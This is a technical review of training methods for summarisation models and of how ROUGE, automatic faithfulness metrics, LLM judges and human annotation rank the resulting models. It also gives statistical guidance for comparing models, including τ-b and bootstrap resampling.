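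Their results for GPT-J on Reddit TL;DR include several alternatives:

| Training | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on references | 89.2 | 26.7 |
| Further SFT on more references | 87.3 | 27.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on human preferences | 88.1 | 27.2 |
| SFT, then PPO on human preferences | 83.1 | 23.6 |
| SFT, then DPO on beam search against sampling | 91.6 | 26.1 |

The PPO model is last on both ROUGE-L and AlignScore, and ROUGE-L ranks the other four models in the reverse order of AlignScore. The differences in ROUGE-L are small, at most 1.4 points, but papers often report differences of this size as progress.

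Beam search is more faithful on average, but not for every source. The exceptions matter more when the two summaries are similar. Choi and colleagues also tried rejecting the greedy summary instead of the sampled one, and the resulting model was useless, with a ROUGE-L of 0.9. They suggest that the two summaries were too alike for the model to learn from. Duong and colleagues had the same problem when their corrupted summaries were too close to the references.

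### Labels from two imperfect metrics

Ye and colleagues kept the idea of generating pairs by decoding, but used metrics to decide which summary was better. Their method has four steps:

1. **Generate.** The model writes two similar summaries of each source. One is the best result of beam search, and the other is either the second-best result or the greedy summary.
2. **Score.** Two metrics, SummaC and SBERTScore, compare each summary with the source. SBERTScore finds the most similar source sentence for each summary sentence, using vectors for whole sentences, and averages the similarities.
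3. **Filter.** A pair stays in the training data only if both metrics give the same summary the higher score.
4. **Train.** DPO makes the higher-scoring summary more likely relative to the other.

A pair might consist of "The council approved the new bridge on Monday" and the same sentence with "Tuesday". Because little else differs, the model is likely to learn about the date from the label, rather than about length or style. The filter also uses only the direction of each preference, so the two metrics do not need a common scale. It removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs.

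The table shows each model before and after this training. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's summary on overall quality.

| Dataset and model | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L | Trained model preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum, BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 65.7 → 83.3 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 51.4% |
| XSum, GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 62.4 → 80.6 | 25.0 → 22.3 | 44.2% |
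| XSum, Llama | 86.1 → 88.7 | 75.1 → 77.4 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 42.0% |
| XSum, DeepSeek | 82.5 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 80.5 | 14.8 → 14.0 | 39.0% |
| TL;DR, BART | 84.9 → 94.2 | 43.2 → 65.6 | 25.8 → 22.4 | 47.2% |
| TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.6 → 93.8 | 30.9 → 46.0 | 26.8 → 22.3 | 46.8% |
| TL;DR, Llama | 91.4 → 93.5 | 73.7 → 84.1 | 15.6 → 15.1 | 43.4% |
| TL;DR, DeepSeek | 89.1 → 90.9 | 66.7 → 75.8 | 15.8 → 15.1 | 40.8% |

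In all eight cases, both faithfulness metrics rose and ROUGE-L fell, so a developer who chose by ROUGE-L would have kept the less faithful model.

The paper labels all the starting models "SFT", which is misleading for Llama and DeepSeek. BART and GPT-J had learned from the datasets' references, but the other two were general instruction-following models with no fine-tuning on either dataset. On XSum, BART started with a ROUGE-L of 36.4 and an AlignScore of 61.9, while Llama started with 19.2 and 86.1. This is what one would expect if BART had learned to add the unsupported details that XSum references contain, but Llama is also newer and larger, so the references are not the only possible reason for the difference.

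The best evidence that the labels matter comes from BART on XSum. With pairs of beam-search and greedy summaries, always preferring the beam-search summary gave an AlignScore of 36.3, far below the starting point, while the filtered labels from the two metrics gave 86.1. With the more varied pairs that Choi and colleagues used, the gap was much smaller (66.4 against 72.0).

Combining metrics helped BART too. With the two best beam-search summaries as pairs, SBERTScore alone raised its AlignScore to 71.4 and SummaC alone to 79.7. Using both metrics without the filter gave 78.5, and removing the pairs on which they disagreed gave 86.6. The filter leaves fewer but cleaner pairs, which did not always improve the results. Across the 16 combinations of model, dataset and pair type, it raised AlignScore in 11 and lowered it in five, including all four for BART and GPT-J on TL;DR.

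Training on general human preferences with RLHF gave a different pattern. On TL;DR, it raised Llama's ROUGE-L from 15.6 to 18.3 but lowered its AlignScore from 91.4 to 90.2 and its FactCC from 73.7 to 64.1. Llama had not been trained on Reddit references before, so the preference data, which contain summaries in that style, may have brought its wording closer to the references. RLHF lowered both ROUGE-L and AlignScore for BART and GPT-J, which had already learned that style.

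The judge preferred the starting model to the more faithful model in seven of the eight comparisons. Each comparison used 500 sources, so a share between about 46% and 54% could be chance, but the more faithful model's share was below that range in five of them. The judge also preferred the RLHF models to the more faithful ones, by about 60% to 40%. The prompt specified summaries without unimportant details, yet the judge often gave more detail as a reason for preferring the other summaries. Ye and colleagues conclude that their models leave out some details to reduce the risk of an error. Whether that is an improvement depends on which details the models leave out, and the study has no measure of completeness to show this.

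### Adding ROUGE to the reward

In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of including ROUGE in the reward for chat summarisation. They first trained Qwen2.5 models with SFT on CSDS, a dataset of Chinese customer-service conversations. They then applied GRPO with one, two or three rewards: BERTScore, ROUGE, and closeness to the reference's length.

| Training | 3B: ROUGE-L | 3B: BERTScore | 7B: ROUGE-L | 7B: BERTScore |
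| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 43.4 | 76.6 | 44.1 | 77.3 |
| GRPO on BERTScore | 41.9 | 83.1 | 42.4 | 83.4 |
| GRPO on BERTScore and ROUGE | 48.9 | 83.2 | 49.8 | 83.5 |
| GRPO on BERTScore, ROUGE and length | 49.2 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 83.6 |

Like ROUGE, BERTScore compares a summary with its reference, but using BERTScore as the only reward lowered ROUGE-L by more than a point. Adding ROUGE to the reward raised ROUGE-L by about seven points and left BERTScore almost unchanged. Even closely related metrics can therefore change differently, depending on which ones the reward includes.

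The researchers could not check faithfulness on CSDS because they had no suitable checker for Chinese. They tested it instead on SAMSum with Qwen3, which can write out its reasoning before the summary or answer directly. They compared the three rewards above with a version that added a fourth, a language model's score for each summary. That score was weighted 40% for covering the key information, 30% for understanding what speakers imply, 20% for faithfulness and 10% for conciseness. They then used HHEM, which was not part of the reward, to check the summaries claim by claim.

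| Qwen3 on SAMSum | ROUGE-L | Faithfulness (HHEM) | Predicted human preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, three rewards | 45.9 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Direct, with the fourth reward | 44.7 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| With reasoning, three rewards | 47.6 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| With reasoning, with the fourth reward | 46.4 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The fourth reward raised faithfulness by 0.13 to 0.15 and lowered ROUGE-L by only about a point, probably because ROUGE was still part of the reward. A developer who needs to keep ROUGE high can therefore still improve faithfulness.

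The faithfulness scores need some caution because HHEM gave the linguists' own reference summaries only 0.75, so it may well mark faithful chat summaries as unfaithful. The preference scores came from a reward model, and no people compared the summaries. The paper also prints the same ROUGE and BERTScore figures for six GPT models on the Chinese dataset as on the English one, which is very unlikely to be correct, so its comparisons with those models are best ignored.

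Putting ROUGE in the reward does not guarantee a higher ROUGE score. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Spanish Clinical Case Report Summarization*, Grazhdanski (2025) trained Llama 3.1 (8B) on 500 case reports with a reward based mainly on BERTScore and ROUGE-L. On validation data, ROUGE-L rose from 0.280 to 0.295. A second version also had both metrics in its reward but had to write a plan before the summary, and its ROUGE-L fell to 0.202.

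SFT on the same reports lowered ROUGE-L to 0.188, although it usually raises it. Recall rose and precision almost halved, which suggests much longer summaries. With the successful GRPO model, precision rose from 0.221 to 0.264 and recall fell from 0.426 to 0.368, so much of its advantage may come from a better summary length. Grazhdanski did not measure faithfulness, which matters more than either score in a medical summary.

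### Summaries that shrink

Length is one of the easiest things for a model to change to increase its reward. In *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 (7B) with GRPO on scores from UniEval, an automatic evaluator of coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. When these scores were the only reward, the summaries became drastically shorter. The researchers attribute this to GRPO's instability, but the reward itself may have contributed, since a very short summary has few places to contradict its source or become incoherent.

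Their remedy is an additional reward based on the compression ratio, here the source's length divided by the summary's:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{1}{1 + (x/\rho)^{\lambda}}, \qquad x = \left|\,\frac{\text{source length}}{\text{summary length}} - \bar{c}\,\right|$$

where c̄ is the average ratio for the human-written summaries in the training set. The researchers set ρ to 16 and λ to 2. The reward is 1 when the ratio equals the average, and it falls slowly at first and then faster. Suppose the average ratio is 14, which is roughly that of CNN/DailyMail, and the article has 784 tokens:

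| Summary length | Ratio | Length reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 tokens | 56 | 0.13 |
| 28 tokens | 28 | 0.57 |
| 56 tokens | 14 | 1.00 |
| 112 tokens | 7 | 0.84 |
| 784 tokens (the whole article) | 1 | 0.60 |

This reward does much more to prevent short summaries than long ones, although the paper calls it a conciseness reward. Copying the entire article gets a slightly higher reward than writing a summary of half the usual length. The reward is a sensible defence against collapse, but a developer worried about padding would need something else.

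Song, Liu and colleagues also changed how the rewards combine. A sum lets a model make up for a poor score on one quality with a high score on another. Their method, hypervolume optimisation (HVO), multiplies instead:

$$r_i = \prod_{k} \min\big(\varepsilon,\ r_i^k - \min_j r_j^k + \delta\big)$$

where r_i^k is summary i's score on quality k, the inner minimum is the lowest score in the group, δ is 0.1 and ε, which caps each factor, is 0.99. If one summary beats the group's worst by 0.2 on each of two qualities, its reward is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If another beats it by 0.4 on one and 0 on the other, its reward is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, although the sums are equal.

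On BillSum, a dataset of US legislation, ordinary GRPO lowered the consistency score from 0.843 to 0.823 while improving the average of the four qualities. HVO raised consistency to 0.853. A model can therefore become less faithful even when faithfulness is part of its reward, if other parts are easier to improve. On CNN/DailyMail, both methods raised consistency, from 0.820 to 0.903 with GRPO and 0.926 with HVO. All these scores come from UniEval, which also supplied the reward, so they are evidence that the training worked as designed but little evidence of whether readers would find the summaries better.

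Preference training can also push length the other way. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models on general instructions and safety examples, in which people tended to prefer longer answers. The DPO model was often less concise than the SFT model, but the PPO model was not. But on Reddit TL;DR, which was not used in training, the DPO model did well on conciseness. These findings are tentative, because people agreed with the LLM judge's binary verdicts on conciseness in only 63.2% of cases.

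### Are the gains in faithfulness real?

A model trained for faithfulness can score higher on faithfulness without having become more careful. It may have learned to satisfy a particular kind of metric, or to copy more or write less, both of which leave fewer chances for error.

The studies differ in how well they guard against the first possibility. Song, Liu and colleagues did not guard against it, because they evaluated with the same metric they used as the reward. Ye and colleagues did better by training on SummaC and SBERTScore and evaluating with AlignScore and FactCC, but SummaC, AlignScore and FactCC are all entailment models and may miss the same errors. They also had ChatGPT look for errors, and it found none in more of the summaries after training.

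Human evidence is scarcer. Choi and colleagues asked people to compare 100 pairs of summaries, each with one summary from their model and one from the model trained on human preferences. The researchers chose the pairs so that AlignScore favoured each model in 50. People's preferences matched AlignScore's in 69 pairs, so the metric does capture something that readers notice. Choi and colleagues' model won 51% of the comparisons, but this is almost no evidence about which model is better, because AlignScore favoured each model in half of the selected pairs. Seethakantha and colleagues' study provides more direct support, since the clinicians counted fewer errors after DPO.

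Copying is a more serious concern. Choi and colleagues repeated their training for three rounds, using the latest model's beam-search summaries as the preferred ones. Faithfulness improved with each round, but the summaries also copied more of their wording from the source. In one example, the third-round summary was nearly the same as the post's title.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied this problem in long answers to questions, which a model writes from retrieved passages. Their reward was the share of sentences that a checker found supported. If ρ is now the share of sentences that the model copies, s_c the share of copied sentences that are supported, and s_a the same share for sentences in the model's own words, then

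$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Suppose the checker accepts 98% of copied sentences and 80% of sentences the model words itself. Raising the copied share from 20% to 80% increases the reward from 0.836 to 0.944, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Qwen3.5 (9B) did learn to copy. The table shows the results on one collection of questions. "Expected answers found" is the share of short correct answers that appear in the model's text.

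| Training | Supported sentences | Copied words | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, penalty for leaving the starting model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8% |

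GRPO made the answers almost perfectly faithful but much less useful, and it increased copying. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the β term in RLHF, stopped the extra copying but more than doubled the refusals. A penalty for copying led the model to refuse most questions. DPO had milder effects, but it also increased copying and shortened the answers.

Pham and colleagues then gave credit sentence by sentence. A sentence gets credit only if the passages support it, the question alone does not, and less than half of it is copied in stretches of five or more words. GRPO then compares each sentence with all the others in the group instead of comparing whole answers. Averaged over five collections, 2.9% of the sentences that Qwen3.5 (9B) wrote in its own words were unsupported, down from 4.7%. The share of copied words fell from 28% to 22%, and the answers grew from 97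 to 109 words.

Those error rates came from a judge that took no part in the training. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 (8B). In its answers to 250 questions, they found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. This is good evidence that training can improve faithfulness without more copying or shorter answers. The results also show that a developer has to design the reward for that purpose, because an ordinary faithfulness reward did not have this effect.

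It is less clear whether the summarisation studies achieved the same. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, the length reward and the large weight on key information make it unlikely that the model improved mainly by writing less, but the paper does not report how much the model copied. Ye and colleagues' models seem to have improved partly by leaving out details. That would also help explain the drop in ROUGE-L, which they define as recall in their appendix.

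The sentence-level reward would need changes before it suited summarisation. The padding in summary C, "Members met in the town hall", is supported by the article, and a model could easily write it without copying five words in a row. The model would be rewarded for a faithful sentence, and nothing in the reward would discourage it from adding more like it.

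## One set of models ranked by each measure, and how to run such a comparison

Few studies report ROUGE scores, automatic faithfulness and conciseness scores, and human checks for the same set of fine-tuned models. Song, Yun and colleagues report all three for six versions of Llama 3. The models date from 2024 and have had several successors, but the results still show how far the rankings can differ.

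The training data come from FeedSum, a dataset that Song and colleagues built and released with the study. They took 2,000 texts from each of seven collections, ranging from news and medical papers to interviews and meetings. Thirteen language models summarised the texts, and an LLM judge scored the summaries in four ways:

| Feedback | Judge | Scores for each summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Llama 3 (8B) | one overall rating from 1 to 5 |
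| C2 | Llama 3 (70B) | one overall rating from 1 to 5 |
| C3 | Llama 3 (70B) | ratings from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness |
| C4 | Llama 3 (70B) | FineSurE percentages for the same three qualities |

For each kind of feedback, the researchers formed 92,000 pairs of preferred and rejected summaries and trained a copy of Llama 3 (8B) on them with DPO. They released the C4 model as SummLlama3-8B, which Liu, Ding and Henao tested under the name SummLLaMA.

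The four kinds of feedback also produced different pairs. Three of the 13 summarisers were older models, such as BART. Under C3, these three wrote 81% of the rejected summaries and only 5% of the preferred ones. Under C4, they wrote 31% of the rejected summaries and 19% of the preferred ones. The C3 pairs therefore mostly contrasted old models with new ones, and Llama 3 probably had little to learn from them.

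### Three rankings of six models

The automatic scores cover 1,400 test texts. The human scores cover 70 summaries per model, for which three annotators marked the supported sentences and the key-facts. For each model, the table gives the average of the three human scores (faithfulness, completeness and conciseness), then each score separately.

| Model | ROUGE-L | FineSurE average | Human average | Human: faithful / complete / concise |
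| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned 8B | 0.231 | 0.632 | 0.774 | 0.902 / 0.636 / 0.784 |
| Untuned 70B | 0.213 | 0.671 | 0.801 | 0.953 / 0.659 / 0.792 |
| 8B, DPO on C1 | 0.240 | 0.628 | 0.787 | 0.868 / 0.669 / 0.826 |
| 8B, DPO on C2 | 0.257 | 0.662 | 0.820 | 0.947 / 0.675 / 0.840 |
| 8B, DPO on C3 | 0.231 | 0.662 | 0.819 | 0.925 / 0.664 / 0.869 |
| 8B, DPO on C4 | 0.234 | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.980 / 0.697 / 0.959 |

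A developer choosing by ROUGE-L would pick C2, although people scored C4 higher on all three qualities. The untuned 70B model is last on ROUGE-L but second on human-judged faithfulness. C1 has a higher ROUGE-L than the untuned 8B model, yet people found fewer of C1's sentences supported.

Kendall's τ summarises the agreement. Because some scores are tied, the calculation needs the version that Deutsch and colleagues use, known as τ-b:

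$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

P is the number of model pairs that both measures put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. T is the number of pairs tied only on the first measure, and U is the number tied only on the second.

The next table shows all 15 pairs of models. People scored the model in each row above the model in each column. In each cell, the first sign is for ROUGE-L and the second is for FineSurE. A + means the measure put the two models in the same order as people did, − means the opposite order, and = means a tie.

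| | C2 | C3 | 70B | C1 | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | − / + | + / + | + / + | − / + | + / + |
| C2 | | + / = | + / − | + / + | + / + |
| C3 | | | + / − | − / + | = / + |
| 70B | | | | − / + | − / + |
| C1 | | | | | + / − |

ROUGE-L has 9 agreeing pairs, 5 reversed pairs and 1 tie, so its τ-b is (9 − 5)/√(15 × 14), or 0.28. FineSurE has 11 agreeing pairs, 3 reversed pairs and 1 tie, which gives a τ-b of 0.55.

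Six models are too few to show that FineSurE is the better metric. A random ordering of six models would match the human order on at least 9 of the 15 pairs 36% of the time, and on at least 11 pairs 14% of the time. The human order is also uncertain, since C2 and C3 differ by only 0.001.

The paper's other scores for the same models are another reason for caution:

| Measure | Agreeing / reversed / tied | τ-b with people | Highest-scoring model |
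| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 9 / 6 / 0 | 0.20 | C2 |
| ROUGE-2 | 12 / 3 / 0 | 0.60 | C4 |
| ROUGE-L | 9 / 5 / 1 | 0.28 | C2 |
| BERTScore F1 | 12 / 1 / 2 | 0.79 | C4 |
| FineSurE, Llama 3 (70B) as judge | 11 / 3 / 1 | 0.55 | C4 |
| FineSurE, GPT-4o as judge | 12 / 3 / 0 | 0.60 | C4 |

ROUGE-2 matches human judgements slightly better than FineSurE does with its original judge, and BERTScore matches them better still. But this evidence is too weak to justify choosing a metric, because the models' scores are so close. C4 leads C2 on ROUGE-2 by 0.188 to 0.187, and all six BERTScores lie between 0.853 and 0.857.

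Splitting the human average into its three parts is more informative:

| Human score | τ-b with ROUGE-L | τ-b with ROUGE-2 | τ-b with FineSurE's score for that quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Conciseness | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Faithfulness | −0.14 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

ROUGE-L does about as well as FineSurE on completeness but much worse on faithfulness and conciseness. This would be expected of a metric that scores how well a summary matches the reference's content without comparing the summary with the source. ROUGE-2's 0.47 on faithfulness fits this explanation less well, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

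In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) measured how uncertain such figures are with larger sets of models. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval's 16 models, the 95% confidence interval for τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 could therefore rank between 9% and 54% of model pairs in the wrong order.

A single model can also change τ a great deal. Lakara and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest Qwen2.5 model with SFT and four variants of DPO. Across these five versions, τ-b between ROUGE-L and faithfulness is −0.63. Including the untuned model, which has the lowest score on both measures, raises τ-b to exactly 0. The −0.63 is itself doubtful because the paper prints two faithfulness scores for the SFT model. With the other score, τ-b for the five is −0.12.

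### Why the human check matters

C4's lead on FineSurE is weak evidence by itself, because the model learned from FineSurE scores given by Llama 3 (70B), and the main automatic evaluation used the same method and judge. A model that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes would also score well. Repeating the evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge helps a little, but it still relies on FineSurE.

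The human scores rule out much of this worry, since the gains of C4 over the untuned 8B model are of similar size:

| | Gain on FineSurE | Gain on human scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | +0.067 | +0.078 |
| Completeness | +0.031 | +0.061 |
| Conciseness | +0.209 | +0.175 |

The model didn't become more faithful by copying more from the source. Song and colleagues measured how many of a summary's word sequences do not occur in the source, and the score fell only slightly, from 0.696 to 0.691.

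However, the human scores come from applying FineSurE's formulas to the annotators' marks, and those formulas don't account for repetition or overloaded sentences. The human check therefore guards against a judge misreading summaries, but not against these gaps in the formulas.

The absolute values of the human and automatic scores are not comparable. The untuned 8B model scores 0.784 for conciseness with human annotators and 0.450 with FineSurE, most likely because the key-facts differ. For the automatic scores, a program extracted key-facts from the reference summaries, which are sometimes very short. In the training data, how-to articles average 1.4 key-facts and interviews 2.6. The annotators used the lists from *UniSumEval*, which average about 11 key-facts per text, so a summary sentence had many more chances to match one.

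### Other ways of training the same model

Song and colleagues also trained Llama 3 (8B) in several other ways, including KTO, which learns from single summaries labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The scores below come from FineSurE with Llama 3 (70B) as the judge, and each average is the unweighted mean of the three.

| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
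| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| SFT on human references | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 | 0.645 |
| SFT on the best of 13 models' summaries | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.672 |
| DPO on faithfulness only | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 | 0.735 |
| DPO on completeness only | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| DPO on conciseness only | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 | 0.754 |
| DPO on all three (C4) | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |
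| PPO on C4 feedback | 0.842 | 0.558 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| KTO on C4 feedback | 0.809 | 0.593 | 0.788 | 0.730 |

(The paper prints C4's completeness as 0.641 and 0.914 in later comparisons. Only 0.614 fits its stated average.)

SFT on human references made the model more concise but lowered faithfulness by nine points and completeness by almost as much. Faithfulness fell even though the model copied more than before. One would expect this model to lead on ROUGE, since it learned from the same kind of references that ROUGE uses for scoring. But the paper's ROUGE results include only the untuned model and C4 from this table, so the study can't confirm the expected reversal in rankings.

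PPO made the model worse on all three scores. Song and colleagues consider their reward model, built on the 8B Llama, too inaccurate because its scores correlated at only 0.78 with evaluations by the 70B model. A better reward model might have changed the result, so this is little evidence against PPO in general.

KTO's average is almost the same as C4's, but its faithfulness is 12 points lower. The average is even more misleading for the model trained on conciseness alone, which has the highest average in the table although its summaries contain fewer than half of the key-facts.

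### Fixing the conditions

A developer comparing fine-tuned models should first give them all the same prompt, as Song and colleagues did, and the same decoding method. Decoding can change faithfulness more than fine-tuning does, so the method should be the one the deployed model will use.

If that method involves random sampling, the scores will vary from run to run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove this variation. Suppose a model writes a faithful summary of an article 60% of the time. At temperature 0 it writes nearly the same summary every time, so the article's score is 1 if that summary is faithful and 0 if it isn't, instead of something near 0.6. This moves the randomness from the sampling to the choice of articles, where repeated runs can't average it out.

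Miller recommends generating several outputs per item instead. With n articles and K summaries of each, the variance of a model's average score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{average of } \sigma_i^2}{K}\right)$$

where x is an article's expected score and σᵢ² is the variance between summaries of article i. In Miller's example, with pass-or-fail scores and evenly spread difficulty, two outputs per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of outputs can cut it by more than two thirds, so after a few summaries per article it is better to add articles.

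Metrics that take little compute should be run on the whole test set. Deutsch and colleagues found that scoring a model on all 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test articles instead of 100 reduced the variance of its average score by about 99%.

A comparison should report the average length of each model's summaries alongside its scores. Song and colleagues give no lengths for their fine-tuned models, so readers can't tell how much of C4's gain in conciseness comes from writing fewer sentences and how much from choosing them better.

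### Choosing a faithfulness metric

The faithfulness metric should not have supplied the reward or preference labels for any of the models. This rule can exclude the strongest metric. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared five automatic evaluators with human faithfulness labels in six domains. FineSurE was the most stable across domains and the best in four of them, ahead of AlignScore, MiniCheck and QAFactEval. For a developer who has trained on FineSurE scores, a weaker metric that played no part in training is still the better choice for an independent check, preferably one of a different type.

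As a precaution, Liu, Ding and Henao repeated their FineSurE evaluation of conciseness and completeness using an LLM judge's ratings. Their fine-tuned Llama still scored higher than both the untuned version and SummLlama3.

One LLM judge is not enough to compare models on faithfulness. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the same 1,000 summaries by a small model. GPT-5.2 reported hallucinations in none of them, while Claude reported them in 25.5%. A blind human check showed that GPT-5.2 was too lenient, giving high faithfulness scores even to summaries with minor factual errors. A judge that finds no hallucinations in any model's summaries cannot rank the models, and a developer who used only that judge might think the models don't hallucinate.

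### Resampling the sources

One model's lead over another may be due to which articles happen to be in the test set. The paired bootstrap estimates how much that lead would vary with other articles of the same kind. It is called paired because it compares the models on the same articles, so an article that is hard for all of them does not distort the comparison.

Suppose a developer checks two models on ten articles and counts a summary as faithful only if the article supports every sentence. P passes on seven articles and Q on four:

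| Articles | P | Q | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P's lead is 3/10, or 0.30. To make one resample, a program draws ten articles at random from these ten, putting each one back before the next draw. Some articles may come up more than once and others not at all. If it draws articles 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9, P's lead in that resample is (3 − 2)/10, or 0.10.

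The program repeats this many times and takes the interval containing the middle 95% of the leads. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes the same procedure with 1,000 resamples. For the ten articles here, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.70, so they do not establish that P is more faithful. With 100 articles in the same proportions, the lead would still be 0.30, but the interval would be about 0.17 to 0.43.

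P leads in 89% of the resamples, but its lead could easily be due to chance. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes a test that calculates how often a gap at least this large would arise if the two models were interchangeable. For each article, the test either flips the sign of the difference or leaves it alone, and with so few articles it can try every combination. Five articles have a non-zero difference, which gives 32 combinations, and 12 of them produce a gap of at least 0.30 in either direction. If the models were interchangeable, a gap this large would therefore arise 37.5% of the time.

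Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many articles, because the standard error of the differences gives nearly the same interval. The bootstrap is more useful for results whose uncertainty has no simple formula, such as a ranking of six models or a value of τ.

The details depend on what the comparison is supposed to show:

- **Related sources.** If the test set has several articles about the same event, the program should draw whole groups of them. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error up to three times too small on reading tests. The same applies to several summaries of one article, which should first become one average score.
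- **Several collections.** An average over seven collections, as in FeedSum, can depend on one of them. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) resampled its tasks, and one model ranked first in 52% of resamples and another in 42%. Without one of the tasks, the figures were 27% and 67%.
- **Methods instead of models.** Fine-tuning is itself partly random. Resampling articles can show that one DPO model beats one SFT model, but a claim about DPO and SFT in general needs several training runs of each.
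- **Metrics instead of models.** To predict how well a metric will rank new models, the program has to resample the models too. Deutsch, Dror and Roth calculated 95% intervals from half of their data and checked them against the other half. On two CNN/DailyMail collections, intervals from resampled articles alone contained the other half's system-level correlation only 68% to 70% of the time. Resampling both articles and models raised this to 94% to 98%.

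Six models make 15 pairs. If none of the models really differed, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would still produce an average of 0.75 false positives per metric. It is better to decide in advance which two or three comparisons matter.

### Matching length and asking people

If one model writes longer summaries, the developer should repeat the comparison at equal length. A lead that disappears at equal length came from how much the model writes. If the models do not keep to a common target length, the developer can compare two models only on articles for which their summaries are similar in length, say within 10% of each other. Those articles may be unusual, for example because they are short, so the result should supplement the full comparison.

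People should then check a random sample of summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues showed the summaries in random order and asked for separate ratings of informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. The separate ratings mattered because the human writers led on faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than them on coherence. The ranking of the five language models also changed between datasets, so the sample should come from the texts that the model will summarise in use.

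Marking sentences and key facts takes more work than rating whole summaries, but it gives scores people can check. Song and colleagues paid just over $750 for annotations of 420 summaries and recruited only people who got a perfect score on a qualification test.

The sample also has to be large enough to detect the gap in question. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 70 texts, the 95% interval is then about ±0.05. That would be just enough to confirm C4's lead of 0.059 over C2, but not C1's lead of 0.013 over the untuned model, which would take more than 900 texts. Estimates by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, based on real annotations, also suggest that smaller gaps need larger samples.

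Having people check summaries on which two automatic judges disagree is a good way to find out which judge to trust. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation* drew half of its 200 summaries from such cases. The random sample is still necessary for estimating a model's error rate, because a sample weighted towards such cases contains too many difficult summaries.

### When no model wins on everything

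The developer should write down what matters most before seeing the scores, because the weights can decide which model ranks first. The table applies three sets of weights to the FineSurE scores above for three of Song and colleagues' DPO models.

| Weights | DPO on faithfulness | DPO on conciseness | DPO on all three (C4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.735 | **0.754** | 0.735 |
| Faithfulness counts double | **0.787** | 0.785 | 0.784 |
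| Completeness counts double | 0.696 | 0.689 | **0.705** |

A different model ranks first under each weighting, and in the second row the three models are practically tied. Someone who tried several weightings after seeing the results could justify choosing any of the three.

Minimum requirements are often easier to defend than weights. For summaries of patients' records, a developer might require a faithfulness score of at least 0.92 and then take the most complete model that qualifies, which is C4 among the models that Song and colleagues trained from Llama 3 (8B). For one-line previews of news articles, the developer might set the faithfulness minimum at 0.85 and then rank by conciseness, which favours the model trained on conciseness alone. ROUGE-L would be the deciding measure only if the summaries had to match an established house style, and then only among models that met the faithfulness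 minimum.
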